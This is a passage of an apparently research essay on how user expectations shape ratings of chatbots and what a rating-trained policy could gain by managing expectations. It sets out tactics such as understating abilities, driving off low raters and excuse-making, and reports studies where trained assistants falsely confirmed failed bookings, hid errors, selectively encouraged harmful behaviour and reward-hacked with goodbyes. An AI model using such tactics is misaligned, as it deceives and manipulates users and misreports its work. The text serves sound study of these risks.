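The researchers suspect that people used the first robot as a baseline for the second. If so, averaging over both orders widens the gap from 0.57 to about 1.21. But judging by the averages, only about seven people tried the robots in each order, so the whole pattern could easily be chance.

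Other studies found no order effect, though some of them were unlikely to detect contrast, which exaggerates a difference between systems without changing which one people prefer. In *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026), 32 people tried two robot systems. Sixteen preferred the one they tried second, 13 preferred the one they tried first, and three had no preference. This is evidence against a general advantage for either position, but preference counts can't reveal contrast. The two systems were also about equally popular, so there was little difference to exaggerate.

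*ParallelPilot* compared 16 people's first and second sessions on five measures, including usability (4.69 against 4.64), and found no significant differences. The researchers say the sample is too small to rule out learning or carry-over. The comparison would also miss a contrast effect if equal numbers of people started with each tool.

Results for secure email programs conflict. *We're on the Same Page* (2015) mentions an earlier study by Atwater and colleagues in which the order of testing strongly affected scores on a standard usability questionnaire. The 2015 study looked for the same effect and found none. People tended to finish faster with whichever of two programs they tried second, perhaps from practice, but that difference was not significant either.

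By far the largest test comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed language models, and then choose one, call it a tie or say that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million of these votes. The site picks the models for each comparison, so whether a voter has just seen strong or weak ones is largely luck. If contrast worked from one comparison to the next, people should have called both answers bad more often after seeing strong models, but they did not.

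This is good evidence against a quick contrast effect on Chatbot Arena, but the result may not apply to people who rate whole conversations. Arena voters already compare two answers side by side, and their consecutive requests may have nothing in common. Someone who books the same kind of trip with two systems in a row has a much more obvious comparison to make between them.

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) uses a design that could test whether experience with one dialogue system affects ratings of the next. Participants worked with a simulated image classifier that was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on their group. After a supposed update, everybody saw the same images with the same 60% accuracy. A dialogue version could give each group a poor, average or good system first, then give everyone the same scripted system. Any difference between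 the groups' ratings of the second system would then be a carry-over effect from the first.

### Did order make error-prone systems popular?

Order matters especially when an experiment has a surprising result. Gordon, Georgila and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Personalization of Spoken Dialogue System Communication Strategies*, had people type requests to a simulated home assistant, such as turning off a washing machine. A hidden person played eight versions of the assistant, which differed in whether they were chatty or formal, whether they spelled out what they had done or merely acknowledged the request, and whether they made deliberate mistakes. Participants rated the versions with mistakes higher on all seven questions. For overall quality, those versions averaged 5.69 out of 7, compared with 4.74 for the versions without mistakes.

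Eighteen people each used four of the eight versions, doing three tasks with each version and giving ratings after every task. The software chose the tasks at random and shuffled the animal pictures that represented the versions, so that a preference for one animal would not favour one version. The paper does not state the order in which people used the versions or how the researchers chose each person's four.

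If the order was balanced, contrast would only have enlarged an existing preference. With c = 0.4, a reported gap of 0.95 would correspond to about 0.68 without contrast. Order alone could have created the preference only if the error-prone versions came mostly at favourable points in the session and position had a large effect. Even if those versions always came at the better point, position would have had to be worth 0.95 points, nearly twice the difference between first and second place in the robot study.

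A bigger worry is that participants did not all use the same versions. Each version had only about nine users, and some of the gap may exist because generous raters happened to get more of the error-prone versions. Gordon and colleagues also used tests that treat ratings as independent, although every participant supplied twelve, which makes the results look more certain than they are. They explain the gap by noting that the assistant always recovered from a mistake at its next turn, which may have made it seem attentive or more human. That may be right, but researchers should test new participants who each use all eight versions in counterbalanced order before anyone tries to build assistants that make mistakes on purpose.

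### Weeks and months of use

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two. People who use a system for months have time to replace what they were told about it with their own experience. Kujala, Mugge and Miron-Shatz (2017), in *The role of expectations in service evaluation*, followed 165 customers of a Finnish mobile payment service. The service was not a dialogue system, but the participants had chosen it themselves and used it in their daily lives. They reported how usable and enjoyable they expected it to be, then how usable and enjoyable they found it after three and six weeks.

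After three weeks, people who had expected more gave higher ratings, which looks like assimilation. After six weeks, their accumulated experience mattered most and the effect of their expectations had weakened. Kujala and colleagues had predicted this. In their model, expectations influence the first impression, and by six weeks they affect ratings only through it.

The study did not assign participants their expectations, so something other than assimilation may explain why higher expectations went with higher ratings. Cheerful people may both expect more and rate higher, and people with newer phones may have had good reasons to be optimistic. Neither explains very well why the link would fade, since people stay cheerful and keep their phones. The evidence for fading is therefore more convincing than the evidence for assimilation. The link may not always fade completely or within six weeks.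 Kujala and colleagues cite Brown and colleagues' survey of software users, in which expectations from just after training still mattered six months later.

If the pattern holds for dialogue systems, a flattering description will affect new users' ratings the most. Most of the experiments on descriptions tested new users.

Expectations can also grow during use. In *The 'skyrocketing expectations' phenomenon in dialogue interfaces*, an unpublished draft from 2003, Dahlbäck describes a pattern that developers of dialogue systems had told each other about informally. People keep to the words that a simple telephone menu offers, and they still adapt to the limits of a slightly better system. But once a system becomes a little more fluent, they suddenly talk to it as if it could understand anything, and it fails, so an improvement can make a system seem worse.

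Dahlbäck's explanation is that people are used to dealing with the world in two ways, by handling objects and by talking to other people. A system that is neither clearly a tool nor clearly a conversation partner pushes them into one or the other. Dahlbäck calls this speculative and offers little evidence. The most relevant is a study by Qvarfordt (2003), in which users preferred interfaces with either no spoken feedback or elaborate, human-like feedback to one with limited speech.

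Under both the hypothesis and the Communicator organisers' belief, people adjust their speech to what they think a system can understand, and the system does worse when they guess wrong. A caller who guesses too low never uses its better abilities, and one who guesses too high runs into its limits. Current language models understand nearly anything people type, so wording is mostly no longer a limit. Fluent replies may still lead users to expect other abilities, such as remembering them next week, but Dahlbäck's draft does not test that.

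### When one language model replaces another

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. These users had used GPT-4o for months before they tried GPT-5, so their reactions are a kind of order effect outside the laboratory.

Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, used a language model to classify Reddit posts about AI systems as positive, neutral or negative. After the release of GPT-5, the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 percentage points and the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 points. More posts complained of declining performance, inconsistent behaviour and a forced upgrade. The release of GPT-5.1 partly reversed these changes, mostly because the angriest complaints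 subsided.

New models do not always disappoint people. After the release of Claude 4, which coincided with a coding tool becoming widely available, positive posts rose by 5.3 points and negative ones fell by 10.5. GPT-4o itself had a mixed reception in 2024. Posts about a gap between expectation and reality rose by 19.4 points, the largest change of any theme in the study. Most of these posts were about voice and video features that OpenAI had demonstrated but not yet released. OpenAI's own presentation had created the expectation, and the result is close to a textbook case of disconfirmation.

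The reactions to GPT-5 mix at least three things that an experiment would separate. For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Lai examined 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. About 13% described practical dependence on GPT-4o. People had learned its quirks and built their prompts and routines around it, and these habits worked less well with its successor. About 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion. Many people also resented having no choice. Posts are a poor substitute for ratings, because angry people have more reason to post, and there was no comparison group that kept the old model.

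That last complaint is about the company more than the model. In a larger collection of posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) counted 8,548 about people's experiences with GPT-4o and 8,787 about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it. A low rating for GPT-5 that month could have had any of these causes, and a system trained on the rating could not distinguish between them.

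Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested many users' complaint that newer models had lost their warmth. They sent the same scripted messages to GPT-4o and two later models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, in 14 emotionally difficult scenarios, including grief, panic attacks and a teenager who self-harms. An automated judge scored 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. Average empathy did not differ significantly between GPT-4o (8.73), o4-mini (8.80) and GPT-5-mini (8.83). The later models were better at noticing a crisis (9.20 for GPT-5-mini against 8.41 for GPT-4o) but more likely to give advice that should come from a professional.

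Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook this change for a loss of empathy, but other explanations are possible. They did not test GPT-5, the model most of the protesters had been given. The judge was a language model, and with scores this close to the top of the scale, it may have missed differences that people notice. The study also used fixed messages, which leaves out the habits that Lai describes. A user who has spent a year learning how to get warm replies from GPT-4o may get cooler ones from its successor with the same words. The study does make it less likely that the newer models were plainly colder to new users.

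### The same models, judged more harshly

Chatbot Arena avoids several of these problems, because voters do not know which models they are judging and many of the models never changed. Chen and colleagues followed votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall level of about 17%. For the fourteen pairs that were often compared in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase for every pair.

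The share of votes rejecting both answers also rose by 1.90 points a month among votes from the same network address, which is how the site tells voters apart. The rise therefore wasn't only due to a more critical public replacing the enthusiasts of 2023. The later people arrived, the more often they rejected both answers in their first vote. In 2024 the stronger model of a pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner, so people still agreed on which answer was better but were less likely to find either good enough.

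Chen and colleagues favour the usual explanation of contrast, that people judge things against what they are used to. As better models appeared, this standard rose, and an answer that would have impressed people in early 2023 became ordinary. This would also explain why newcomers were stricter, since they may have used better models elsewhere. The explanation fits the absence of quick contrast if the standard reflects hundreds of past answers, because one more strong answer would then barely change it.

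The main alternative explanation is that requests became harder. The increase remained after the researchers controlled for language, length, subject and several labels of difficulty. However, the data did not include the text of the requests, so people may have learned to ask questions that older models get wrong in ways the labels do not capture. Voters may also have become better at spotting mistakes, which Chen and colleagues count as a form of pickiness. In the disconfirmation model, spotting more mistakes would lower perceived performance, while a rising standard would raise expectations, and the two effects cannot be separated using the votes.

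Models across the whole site improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet voters called both answers bad in 20.6% of comparisons at the end, up from 19.4% at the beginning. In the payment study, early expectations faded as people got to know one service, but on this site the standard kept rising because other systems improved, so a system that stayed the same lost approval. A reward model trained on verdicts from 2023 would therefore predict the approval of people who were easier to please than users in 2024.

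## What would a policy rewarded by ratings gain from managing expectations?

In most of the experiments on descriptions, researchers told people what to expect. A dialogue system can do the same in its opening message, and if its policy learns from ratings, training will help shape that message. The system could then get higher ratings by changing what users expect, without serving them any better.

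### How training picks an opening

In the equation that Walker used to train ELVIS, the value of an action depends on the situations that follow from it. The user's expectation is part of the situation, because two users at the same point in the same conversation may give different ratings if one expects more than the other. A policy cannot observe this expectation, but its words can change it. Replacing one opening message with another changes the average rating by roughly

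a·ΔQ + c·ΔE

Here ΔQ is the change in how well the system serves its users, ΔE is the change in what they expect, and a and c are how strongly each affects the rating. When contrast outweighs assimilation, c is negative. Training uses only the sum of these effects, so it cannot distinguish better service from expectation management.

In the experiment by Khadpe and colleagues, ratings were 0.44 points higher (4.02 against 3.58) when expectations were 0.69 points lower, which makes c about −0.64 if the metaphors affected ratings only through expected usability. Suppose a policy can open with a modest or a confident message, and that these have the same effects as the metaphors. If it initially uses each half the time, its average rating is 3.80.

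A common training method compares each rating with the recent average. If the rating is higher, the method makes the words that the policy used more likely, and if it is lower, less likely. Conversations with the modest opening earn 0.22 points more than the average and those with the confident opening earn 0.22 less, so the modest opening becomes more common. Let p be the share of conversations that open modestly, and θ the adjustable number in the policy that sets this share through p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). On average, each conversation changes θ by

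η · p(1 − p) · (4.02 − 3.58)

where η is the step size. This is positive as long as the policy still uses both openings, so p keeps rising towards 1. The formula contains the difference between the average ratings but not the reason for it. It would be the same if the modest message had reminded travellers to have their dates ready and so made booking easier. Nothing in the process requires the policy to intend anything, or even to represent what users expect.

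Individual ratings vary a lot, with standard deviations of 0.72 after the low-competence metaphors and 1.07 after the high-competence ones. A randomly chosen confident conversation would earn more than a modest one over a third of the time. But a researcher who wanted an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would need only

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.72² + 1.07²) / 0.44² ≈ 67

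rated conversations per opening. Training does not have to wait for significance. After ten conversations with each opening, the modest one would already have the higher average about 86% of the time. If the true difference were half as large, the researcher would need about 270 conversations per opening, which is still few for a system in public use.

The policy could even learn to serve people worse. If a is 0.6, as in the earlier example with stronger contrast, an opening that lowers expectations by 0.69 points can reduce the quality of service by up to 0.7 points and still raise the average rating. A long apology that delays every answer might have this effect.

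### Would a warning work like a metaphor?

The slope of −0.64 depends on the assumption that the metaphors worked only by changing expected usability. In Khadpe and colleagues' second study, the middle schooler metaphor ranked last for cooperation, which casts some doubt on that assumption, though the ranking could be due to chance.

A real assistant is also more likely to warn users that it makes mistakes than to introduce itself as a toddler. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) tested such warnings in two experiments, using an email assistant that highlighted meeting requests and got half of its decisions right. Users in pre-tests had expected about 75%. In the first experiment, some of the 116 participants whose answers counted saw a dial showing the true accuracy. Afterwards they estimated it at about 68%, compared with 79% among people who had not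 seen the dial. Showing the correct figure therefore removed less than half of the overestimate.

A warning that lowers expectations by 11 points on a scale from 0 to 100 would lower them by about 0.46 points on Khadpe and colleagues' scale from 1 to 5. Intention to adopt fell by only 0.15 points for each extra point of expected competence between their "young student" and "trained professional" metaphors. If ratings respond equally weakly, the warning would raise them by about 0.07 points, and detecting the gain would take about 2,700 rated conversations per opening instead of 67. Large companies easily collect that many, but the incentive would be much smaller than the toddler result suggests.

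In the second experiment, people used the assistant to deal with 20 emails. Both versions of the assistant were right half the time, but one mostly erred by missing requests and the other by highlighting sentences that were not requests. Some people went straight to the task, while others first saw the accuracy dial, examples of the assistant's decisions, or a slider for choosing between more and fewer detections.

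| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | No preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Version that missed requests | 3.86 | 4.43 |
| Version that highlighted too much | 5.85 | 5.52 |

Preparation seemed to help only the version that disappointed people. Kocielnik and colleagues report p = 0.05 for its gain of 0.57 points, but their averages and the group sizes they give for this comparison imply p ≈ 0.19. The evidence is better for acceptance, an average of five questions such as whether people would use the assistant or recommend it, which rose from 4.56 to 5.23. People looked at the preparation for only about 15 seconds on average. They were more willing to use the assistant afterward, but the preparation did not significantly change how accurately or quickly they worked.

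The slider had the clearest effect on acceptance, but it may not have worked by lowering expectations. In the first experiment, its main effect was to make people feel more in control. In the second, the assistant behaved according to its assigned version, so the slider apparently didn't affect what it did. A policy rewarded for acceptance could therefore learn to offer users choices that don't affect its behavior.

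*Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) tested warnings more directly, in customer service. In the study, 302 people imagined being angry customers of a camera shop and went through a scripted chat that left their question unresolved. The chatbot was either an "Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", which had a face and spoke in the first person. Half the participants first read that the chatbot would do its best but was just a bot, so "please don't get your hopes too high". All participants rated their expectations of the chatbot and, after the chat, their opinion of the company, on scales from 1 to 7.

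| | Expectation, no warning | Expectation, warning | Company rating, no warning | Company rating, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamie | 5.34 | 3.73 | 3.90 | 4.32 |
| Automated centre | 4.53 | 3.83 | 4.63 | 4.25 |

The warning lowered expectations of both chatbots, but the company's rating rose when the chatbot was Jamie and fell when it was the automated centre. The average over both rose by only 0.02 points. Judging by the paper's other tests, neither the rise nor the fall would be significant alone, though the difference between them was significant (p = 0.04). People thought the chatbot had done about equally well with and without the warning.

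If lowering expectations raised ratings at a fixed rate, the warning should have helped in both cases. It may have helped Jamie because a human name and face had raised hopes that the chat could not meet, while users expected less of the automated centre and the warning mainly drew attention to its weakness. A policy trained on these company ratings would learn to warn users when it appeared as Jamie. If it could also choose how to appear, it would get the highest ratings by appearing as the automated centre and giving no warning.

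### The users who leave

A modest opening may put some users off. Khadpe and colleagues discarded the data of people who left midway, so their averages would not show this. If training counts a user who leaves as a rating of zero, and everyone stays after the confident opening, the modest opening pays only if the share of users who stay, s, satisfies

s × 4.02 > 3.58

This requires s to be above 0.89, so the modest opening can lose no more than about 11% of the users the confident one would have kept.

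The limit depends on how departures are scored. The modest opening can drive away almost 15% of users if each departure counts as 1, the worst rating on the scale, and 43% if it counts as a neutral 3. If training uses only completed ratings, departures don't lower the reward.

A policy can raise its average rating just by driving away users who would rate it low. Suppose half of all users are patient and would give a 4.5, while the other half are impatient and would give a 3, for an average of 3.75. An opening that makes every impatient user leave before rating raises the average to 4.5 without changing anyone's opinion. If each departure counted as a zero, the average would fall to 2.25.

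Customers may rate only a small share of conversations. Crolic and colleagues also analysed 461,689 conversations between a telephone company's customers and its chatbot over about a year. Customers could give one to five stars at the end, but only 7.5% of conversations received a rating. At that rate, collecting 70 ratings for each of two openings would take about 1,900 conversations, or a day and a half of this company's traffic. The ratings would not show how many of the customers who left no rating had given up.

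If users see the modest description before they decide whether to start, the loss would probably exceed 11%, because people had little interest in trying Khadpe and colleagues' bot when it was described with low-competence metaphors.

Khadpe and colleagues therefore suggest attracting users with a competent image and lowering expectations just after the conversation begins. The bot might praise the user's first question, then say that it is still learning and ask for patience. It might also introduce itself as a trainee who will grow into a professional. They did not test either idea. But a policy usually controls what happens after a user arrives, while someone else handles the advertising, so training on ratings could produce the same combination without anyone planning it. The modest message would then drive few users away, because they would have already started the conversation.

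### Other ways to raise a rating

The simplest method is to understate the system's abilities. Human designers already do this. Crolic and colleagues quote the introduction of a bot from the workplace messaging service Slack: "I try to be helpful (But I'm still just a bot. Sorry!)". Others do the opposite, such as T-Mobile Austria, which gave its chatbot Tinka an IQ of 18,456.

A system can also set low expectations for a particular result, for example by telling a traveller that a refund may take ten days when most take three. The best evidence that this can work comes from *Strategic Expectation Setting of Delivery Time on Marketplaces* (Xie, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), an analysis of orders on a large food delivery platform. Customers were more likely to order again when their food came sooner than the platform had estimated, and less likely when it came later. A platform can therefore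 gain repeat orders from a cautious estimate without delivering any faster. Xie and colleagues measured purchases, not ratings, so the effect is harder to dismiss as a change in how people answer a question.

A policy could also manage expectations by telling users about a fallback. According to QUT, a study co-authored by Paula Dootson found that customers were less likely to become aggressive after a chatbot failed if they had learned early on that a human could step in. If a human really is available, telling users so is useful to them and also limits disappointment. But a policy trained only on ratings would earn the same reward for mentioning a human who is never available, at least until users asked for one.

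The evidence for warm self-descriptions is weaker. Khadpe and colleagues' warm metaphors made people more interested in trying the bot (2.48 against 1.96) and lengthened conversations, but did not significantly raise usability ratings, so a warm opening might do more to keep users than to please them. It can also backfire if it makes a system seem more human. In another of Crolic and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot called "Jamie" raised expectations from 4.94 to 5.50, and angry customers were less willing to buy than with the automated version (2.73 against 3.57). However, their analysis attributed only a small part of that drop to expectations.

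A system can redirect the blame when something goes wrong. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that a bot could respond to a question it hasn't understood by saying that earlier users meant different things by it, then asking the user to reword it. They suggest this to soften disappointment, but did not test it. A policy might learn to use the excuse even when there were no earlier users.

Steering people towards easy goals could raise ratings even more. Poncho, a weather chatbot, told people, "I'm good at talking about the weather. Other stuff, not so good". This was useful guidance if true. But if easy requests average 4.5 and hard ones 3.0, a policy that persuades a fifth of its users to replace a hard request with an easy one raises its average rating by 0.3 points, even if it could have helped with the hard request. There is no experimental evidence on this, but in interviews that Khadpe and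 colleagues cite, people who had seen voice assistants fail limited themselves to simple tasks without being told to.

A policy that controls when the rating form appears could also ask for a rating just after a success. Since the end of a conversation often affects ratings more than the middle, this might raise the score without any other change. This isn't strictly expectation management, because the user's expectations stay the same, but the reward would favour either tactic if it raised ratings. I know of no experiment in which a system chose when to ask for a rating.

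### What is the best promise?

Kopalle and Lehmann (2006), in *Setting Quality Expectations When Entering a Market*, modelled how much a company should promise if it wants to attract customers and also bring them back. The company sells in two periods, and customers form their expectations partly from advertising and partly from other sources that reflect the true quality. Higher expectations lead more people to buy in the first period, but make those buyers less satisfied and less likely to return in the second.

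Kopalle and Lehmann estimated the effects on satisfaction from a study in which 200 people in shopping malls imagined buying tyres of an unfamiliar brand. Participants stated how long they expected the tyres to last, learned how long they did last and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. With Q for the actual life of the tyres and E for the expected life, both in tens of thousands of miles, the equation for a customer of average sensitivity to disappointment is

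Satisfaction = 3.40 + 0.34·Q + 0.90·(Q − E) − 0.15·(Q − E)²

The squared term means that each further pleasant surprise adds less, while each further disappointment hurts more.

In the model's base case, the most profitable tyres last 37,500 miles and the company advertises 45,000, an exaggeration of 20%. The table shows what happens with other claims. The first three result columns come from the model, and the last applies the satisfaction equation to a typical buyer, who weighs the advertising and the true quality equally.

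| Advertised life (miles) | Chance of buying, first period | Chance of buying, second period | Profit | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.253 | 0.415 | 7.60 | 5.35 |
| 30,000 | 0.264 | 0.421 | 7.76 | 4.99 |
| 40,000 | 0.273 | 0.423 | 7.85 | 4.56 |
| 50,000 | 0.283 | 0.419 | 7.84 | 4.05 |
| 60,000 | 0.294 | 0.411 | 7.76 | 3.47 |

From the most modest claim to the boldest, profit hardly changes, but satisfaction falls by almost two points. A company that cared only about its buyers' satisfaction would advertise 20,000 miles or less for tyres that last nearly twice as long, while a company that cared about profit would have a reason to promise more. A policy trained on completed ratings is like the first company, because the average leaves out people who never buy.

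The numbers apply to tyres, whose life is easy to measure, so contrast may be stronger than it would be for a conversation. The satisfaction equation also has no term for assimilation. In this model, exaggeration benefits the seller because it brings in buyers and because some of the high expectation carries over into the second period, not because it makes buyers happier with their tyres.

How much a company should promise also depends on its customers. Kopalle and Lehmann found that a company should exaggerate less if repeat sales matter more or if customers are more sensitive to disappointment, and more if customers are slow to revise their expectations. It should also exaggerate less when customers trust its advertising, because exaggeration then disappoints them more. By the same reasoning, a chatbot has more to gain from modesty if its users believe what it says about itself.

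Real retailers face a similar trade-off. *Sooner or Later?*, a study of online shops, notes that an ambitious delivery estimate may win orders but also lower satisfaction and increase returns. Xie and colleagues concluded that cautious estimates gained more in later orders than they lost in immediate ones. But Emory Business' *Optimizing the delivery speed promise can boost sales* (2020), an article on research with the retailer Collage.com, warns that cautious promises can be costly. A shop notices the orders it loses, which limits how far it will understate its speed.

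*Setting Customer Expectation in Service Delivery* (Ho and Zheng, 2004) models companies that compete for market share by announcing a maximum delivery time. With two companies, the result resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Developers who compete on ratings could face a similar dilemma. If modest openings raise ratings, each developer gains by using one while the others do not. If all of them use one, no system moves up the ranking, and users can no longer learn from a system's opening what it can do.

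### When the incentive would be weak

A policy can learn to use an opening only if it sometimes tries it. In the training formula, the average change is proportional to p(1 − p), so the change for a modest opening that appears in 1% of conversations is about 25 times smaller than for one that appears in half of them. Language models produce varied text and were trained on many human apologies, so some modest openings are likely to occur.

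To gain from managing expectations, a policy must also be rated by someone whose expectations it has influenced. A user who rates a whole conversation meets this condition. It is less clear that an annotator who compares two finished answers does, because a modest sentence in one may just look worse next to a confident answer. The argument therefore applies more directly to training on users' own ratings than to the pairwise votes used to train many reward models.

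The effect may fade as people gain experience. In the tyre study, people closed about 70% of the gap between their expectation and the actual quality after one purchase. If chatbot users learned as fast, an opening that raised ratings by 0.44 points in their first conversation would raise them by about 0.13 in the second and 0.04 in the third. The gain would average only 0.03 points over twenty conversations, and detecting it would take about 13,000 rated conversations per opening. Repeating the message might not help much, because users would have seen what the system can do. Xie and colleagues similarly found that customers with a consistent delivery history reacted less to a single early or late order.

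Even if the effect fades with experience, it would still work on new users, and a policy that can recognise them could learn to lower expectations only for them. Conversations are also harder to judge than tyres, so users may learn more slowly. An earlier paper by Kopalle and Lehmann, *The Effects of Advertised and Observed Quality*, found in two shopping experiments that people discounted good news about a new product and accepted bad news more readily. A system may therefore lower expectations more easily than it can raise them. In the same experiments, however, observed quality influenced expectations more than advertising did.

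Improving the service could raise ratings more than managing expectations. In Kocielnik and colleagues' experiment, changing which mistakes the assistant made shifted satisfaction by two points among people who had received no preparation, while preparing them raised it by about half a point. Crolic and colleagues found that angry customers rated the company 5.36 when the chatbot solved their problem and 4.68 when it did not. Using a humanlike chatbot with a face lowered the company's rating by 0.78 points when the problem remained unsolved, but made no significant difference when it was solved. Both experiments suggest that presentation matters most when the service disappoints. Disappointing conversations may become rarer as systems improve, unless users' standards rise as well.

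Training can improve both the service and the opening, but the opening may be easier to improve because it appears in every conversation. Suppose a system badly handles a kind of request that comes up in 2% of conversations, and fixing this would raise the rating of those conversations by two points. The fix would add 0.04 points to the overall average. It would take eleven such fixes to match an opening that adds 0.44 points, and each would have to be learned from only 2% of the data.

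The direction of the incentive is the least certain part. *How to Build a Likable Chatbot*, a Stanford HAI article by Khadpe's co-author Krishna, asserts that projecting high competence harms a bot however competent it really is. Their experiment could not show this, because the bot always performed as well as a person. People who read a low-competence metaphor without using the bot were less willing to cooperate with it or tolerate its errors than people who read a high-competence one (1.58 against 2.80). A modest description may therefore make users more forgiving only after a good conversation, and a poor conversation may just confirm it.

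If assimilation is stronger than contrast, as it seemed to be in the phone experiment, c is positive and the same training makes the confident opening more common. The policy would still learn to manage expectations, but by overselling itself instead of being modest. If c were +0.3, for example, an opening that raised expectations by one point would raise the rating by 0.3 points without any improvement in service.

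A policy has no incentive to mislead users if ratings are highest when they expect exactly what they get, as in the earlier example where shortfalls weighed more than surpluses. If it could predict its own failures, it would get the highest ratings by warning users before difficult requests and sounding confident before easy ones, as an honest assistant would. If contrast is stronger throughout, it would get higher ratings by warning users before easy requests too.

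## Have trained systems been seen to influence the people who rate them?

Yes, researchers have seen trained systems flatter people, hide failures and argue persuasively for wrong answers. These tactics make the service look better or the user feel better. Lowering users' expectations would work differently, by changing the standard by which they judge the service. There seems to be no published experiment in which a system learned to earn higher ratings this way, for example by understating its abilities or promising less.

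### A booking assistant that hid its failures

The result closest to expectation management comes from a study of simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, using a second language model that played the user and rated replies from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and they repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

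In one setting, the assistant tried to book flights, hotels, restaurants or events with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the error message, and they tended to give low ratings when the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened. It also learned to cast doubt on the plan, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

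The last tactic, talking the user out of the trip, comes closest to expectation management. It changes what the user wants from the conversation, so the missing ticket no longer counts as a failure. This is a version of steering people towards goals the system can meet. A false confirmation instead makes the user think the system performed better than it did. But talking the user out of the trip doesn't lower their expectations of the assistant itself. The obvious way to do that would have been to admit that the tool was broken, and training made such admissions rarer.

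The set-up made concealment easy to learn. The assistant's instructions said that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one, and the simulated user's instructions said that the user disliked errors. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce such tactics when raters reward them, but not how often real users would reward them. Neither set of instructions mentioned how well the user expected the assistant to do. A language model playing a user might still react to a modest opening as people do, but the study did not test this.

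In another setting, users asked whether to try something risky, such as online bingo. If they went ahead, the simulation had them enjoy it, which could raise their later ratings. The assistant learned to leave out the risks. This did change users' expectations, but their expectations of the bingo rather than of the assistant.

### Different treatment for different users

A policy could use modesty selectively only if it could tell which users respond to it. Williams and colleagues tested a similar ability with simulated therapy users who described temptations such as gambling or overspending. Some of these users rewarded encouragement to give in, and the rest rewarded advice to stop. The assistant saw notes about each user, which suggested that those who rewarded encouragement were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

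Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the assistant learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. In one variation, half the users rewarded encouragement, and the notes about users differed only in saying that these users liked red and the others liked blue. The assistant learned to treat the two groups differently even faster than when the notes hinted at gullibility.

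In another variation, the two groups began with identical notes and messages, so the assistant could tell them apart only by how the conversation went. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded encouragement and in 20% of those with the others.

These simulated users were unusually consistent because their instructions stated what they would like to hear. Real people sometimes score nearly identical replies very differently, which would make a small group harder to learn from. Still, the results make it plausible that a policy could learn to lower expectations only for users whose ratings change when it does.

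### Safeguards that changed the tactic

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing in examples from standard safety training. These examples had little effect in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. They did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was.

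They also used another language model to remove problematic conversations before each round of training. They tried four versions of this filter, and none was clearly best. In the booking setting, a filter could stop the false confirmations, but the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking.

In one example, a user planning a trip to Bali said they were worried about monkeys at the temples, and the flight search then failed. The researchers had asked the assistant to write private notes before replying. After training with the filter, the assistant planned in its notes to suggest other dates or destinations that might have fewer monkeys, but after training without it, the assistant wrote that mentioning the error would not be helpful.

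The filter's instructions described hiding errors from the user as deception, but friendly advice about monkeys does not look harmful. An opening that modestly understates the assistant's abilities would probably look even less harmful. The public tests would be unlikely to catch it either, because they check things like whether a model changes a quiz answer to agree with the user.

### Hearts from real users

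*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* provides evidence from users of Meta's chatbot. The developers trained three versions that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to predicted "Love" reactions (hearts), then tested each on at least a million user requests.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Responses containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
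| 0 | (baseline) | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

As hearts went up, helpfulness scores from the reward model trained on experts' votes went down. The version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. In another example, a response saying how nice it had been to chat had a high predicted chance of a heart, even though it was a reply to a greeting.

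The developers describe the goodbyes as reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the reward. Users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. But the goodbyes can explain only a small part of the 28% gain in hearts. The share of such messages rose by about 2 percentage points, and if each was twice as likely to receive a heart, hearts would rise by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from the warmer, more cheerful tone that the developers noticed. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

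A warmer tone may simply make a conversation more pleasant, so it need not involve expectations. A second change is a little more relevant to expectations. Both versions trained on hearts ended about half as many responses with a question such as "How can I help you further?" The developers' explanation is that training favoured anything that closed the conversation. A less simple possibility is that dropping the offer of more help could be a way of promising less, because such an offer creates an expectation that the next answer has to meet. The developers did not measure what users expected.

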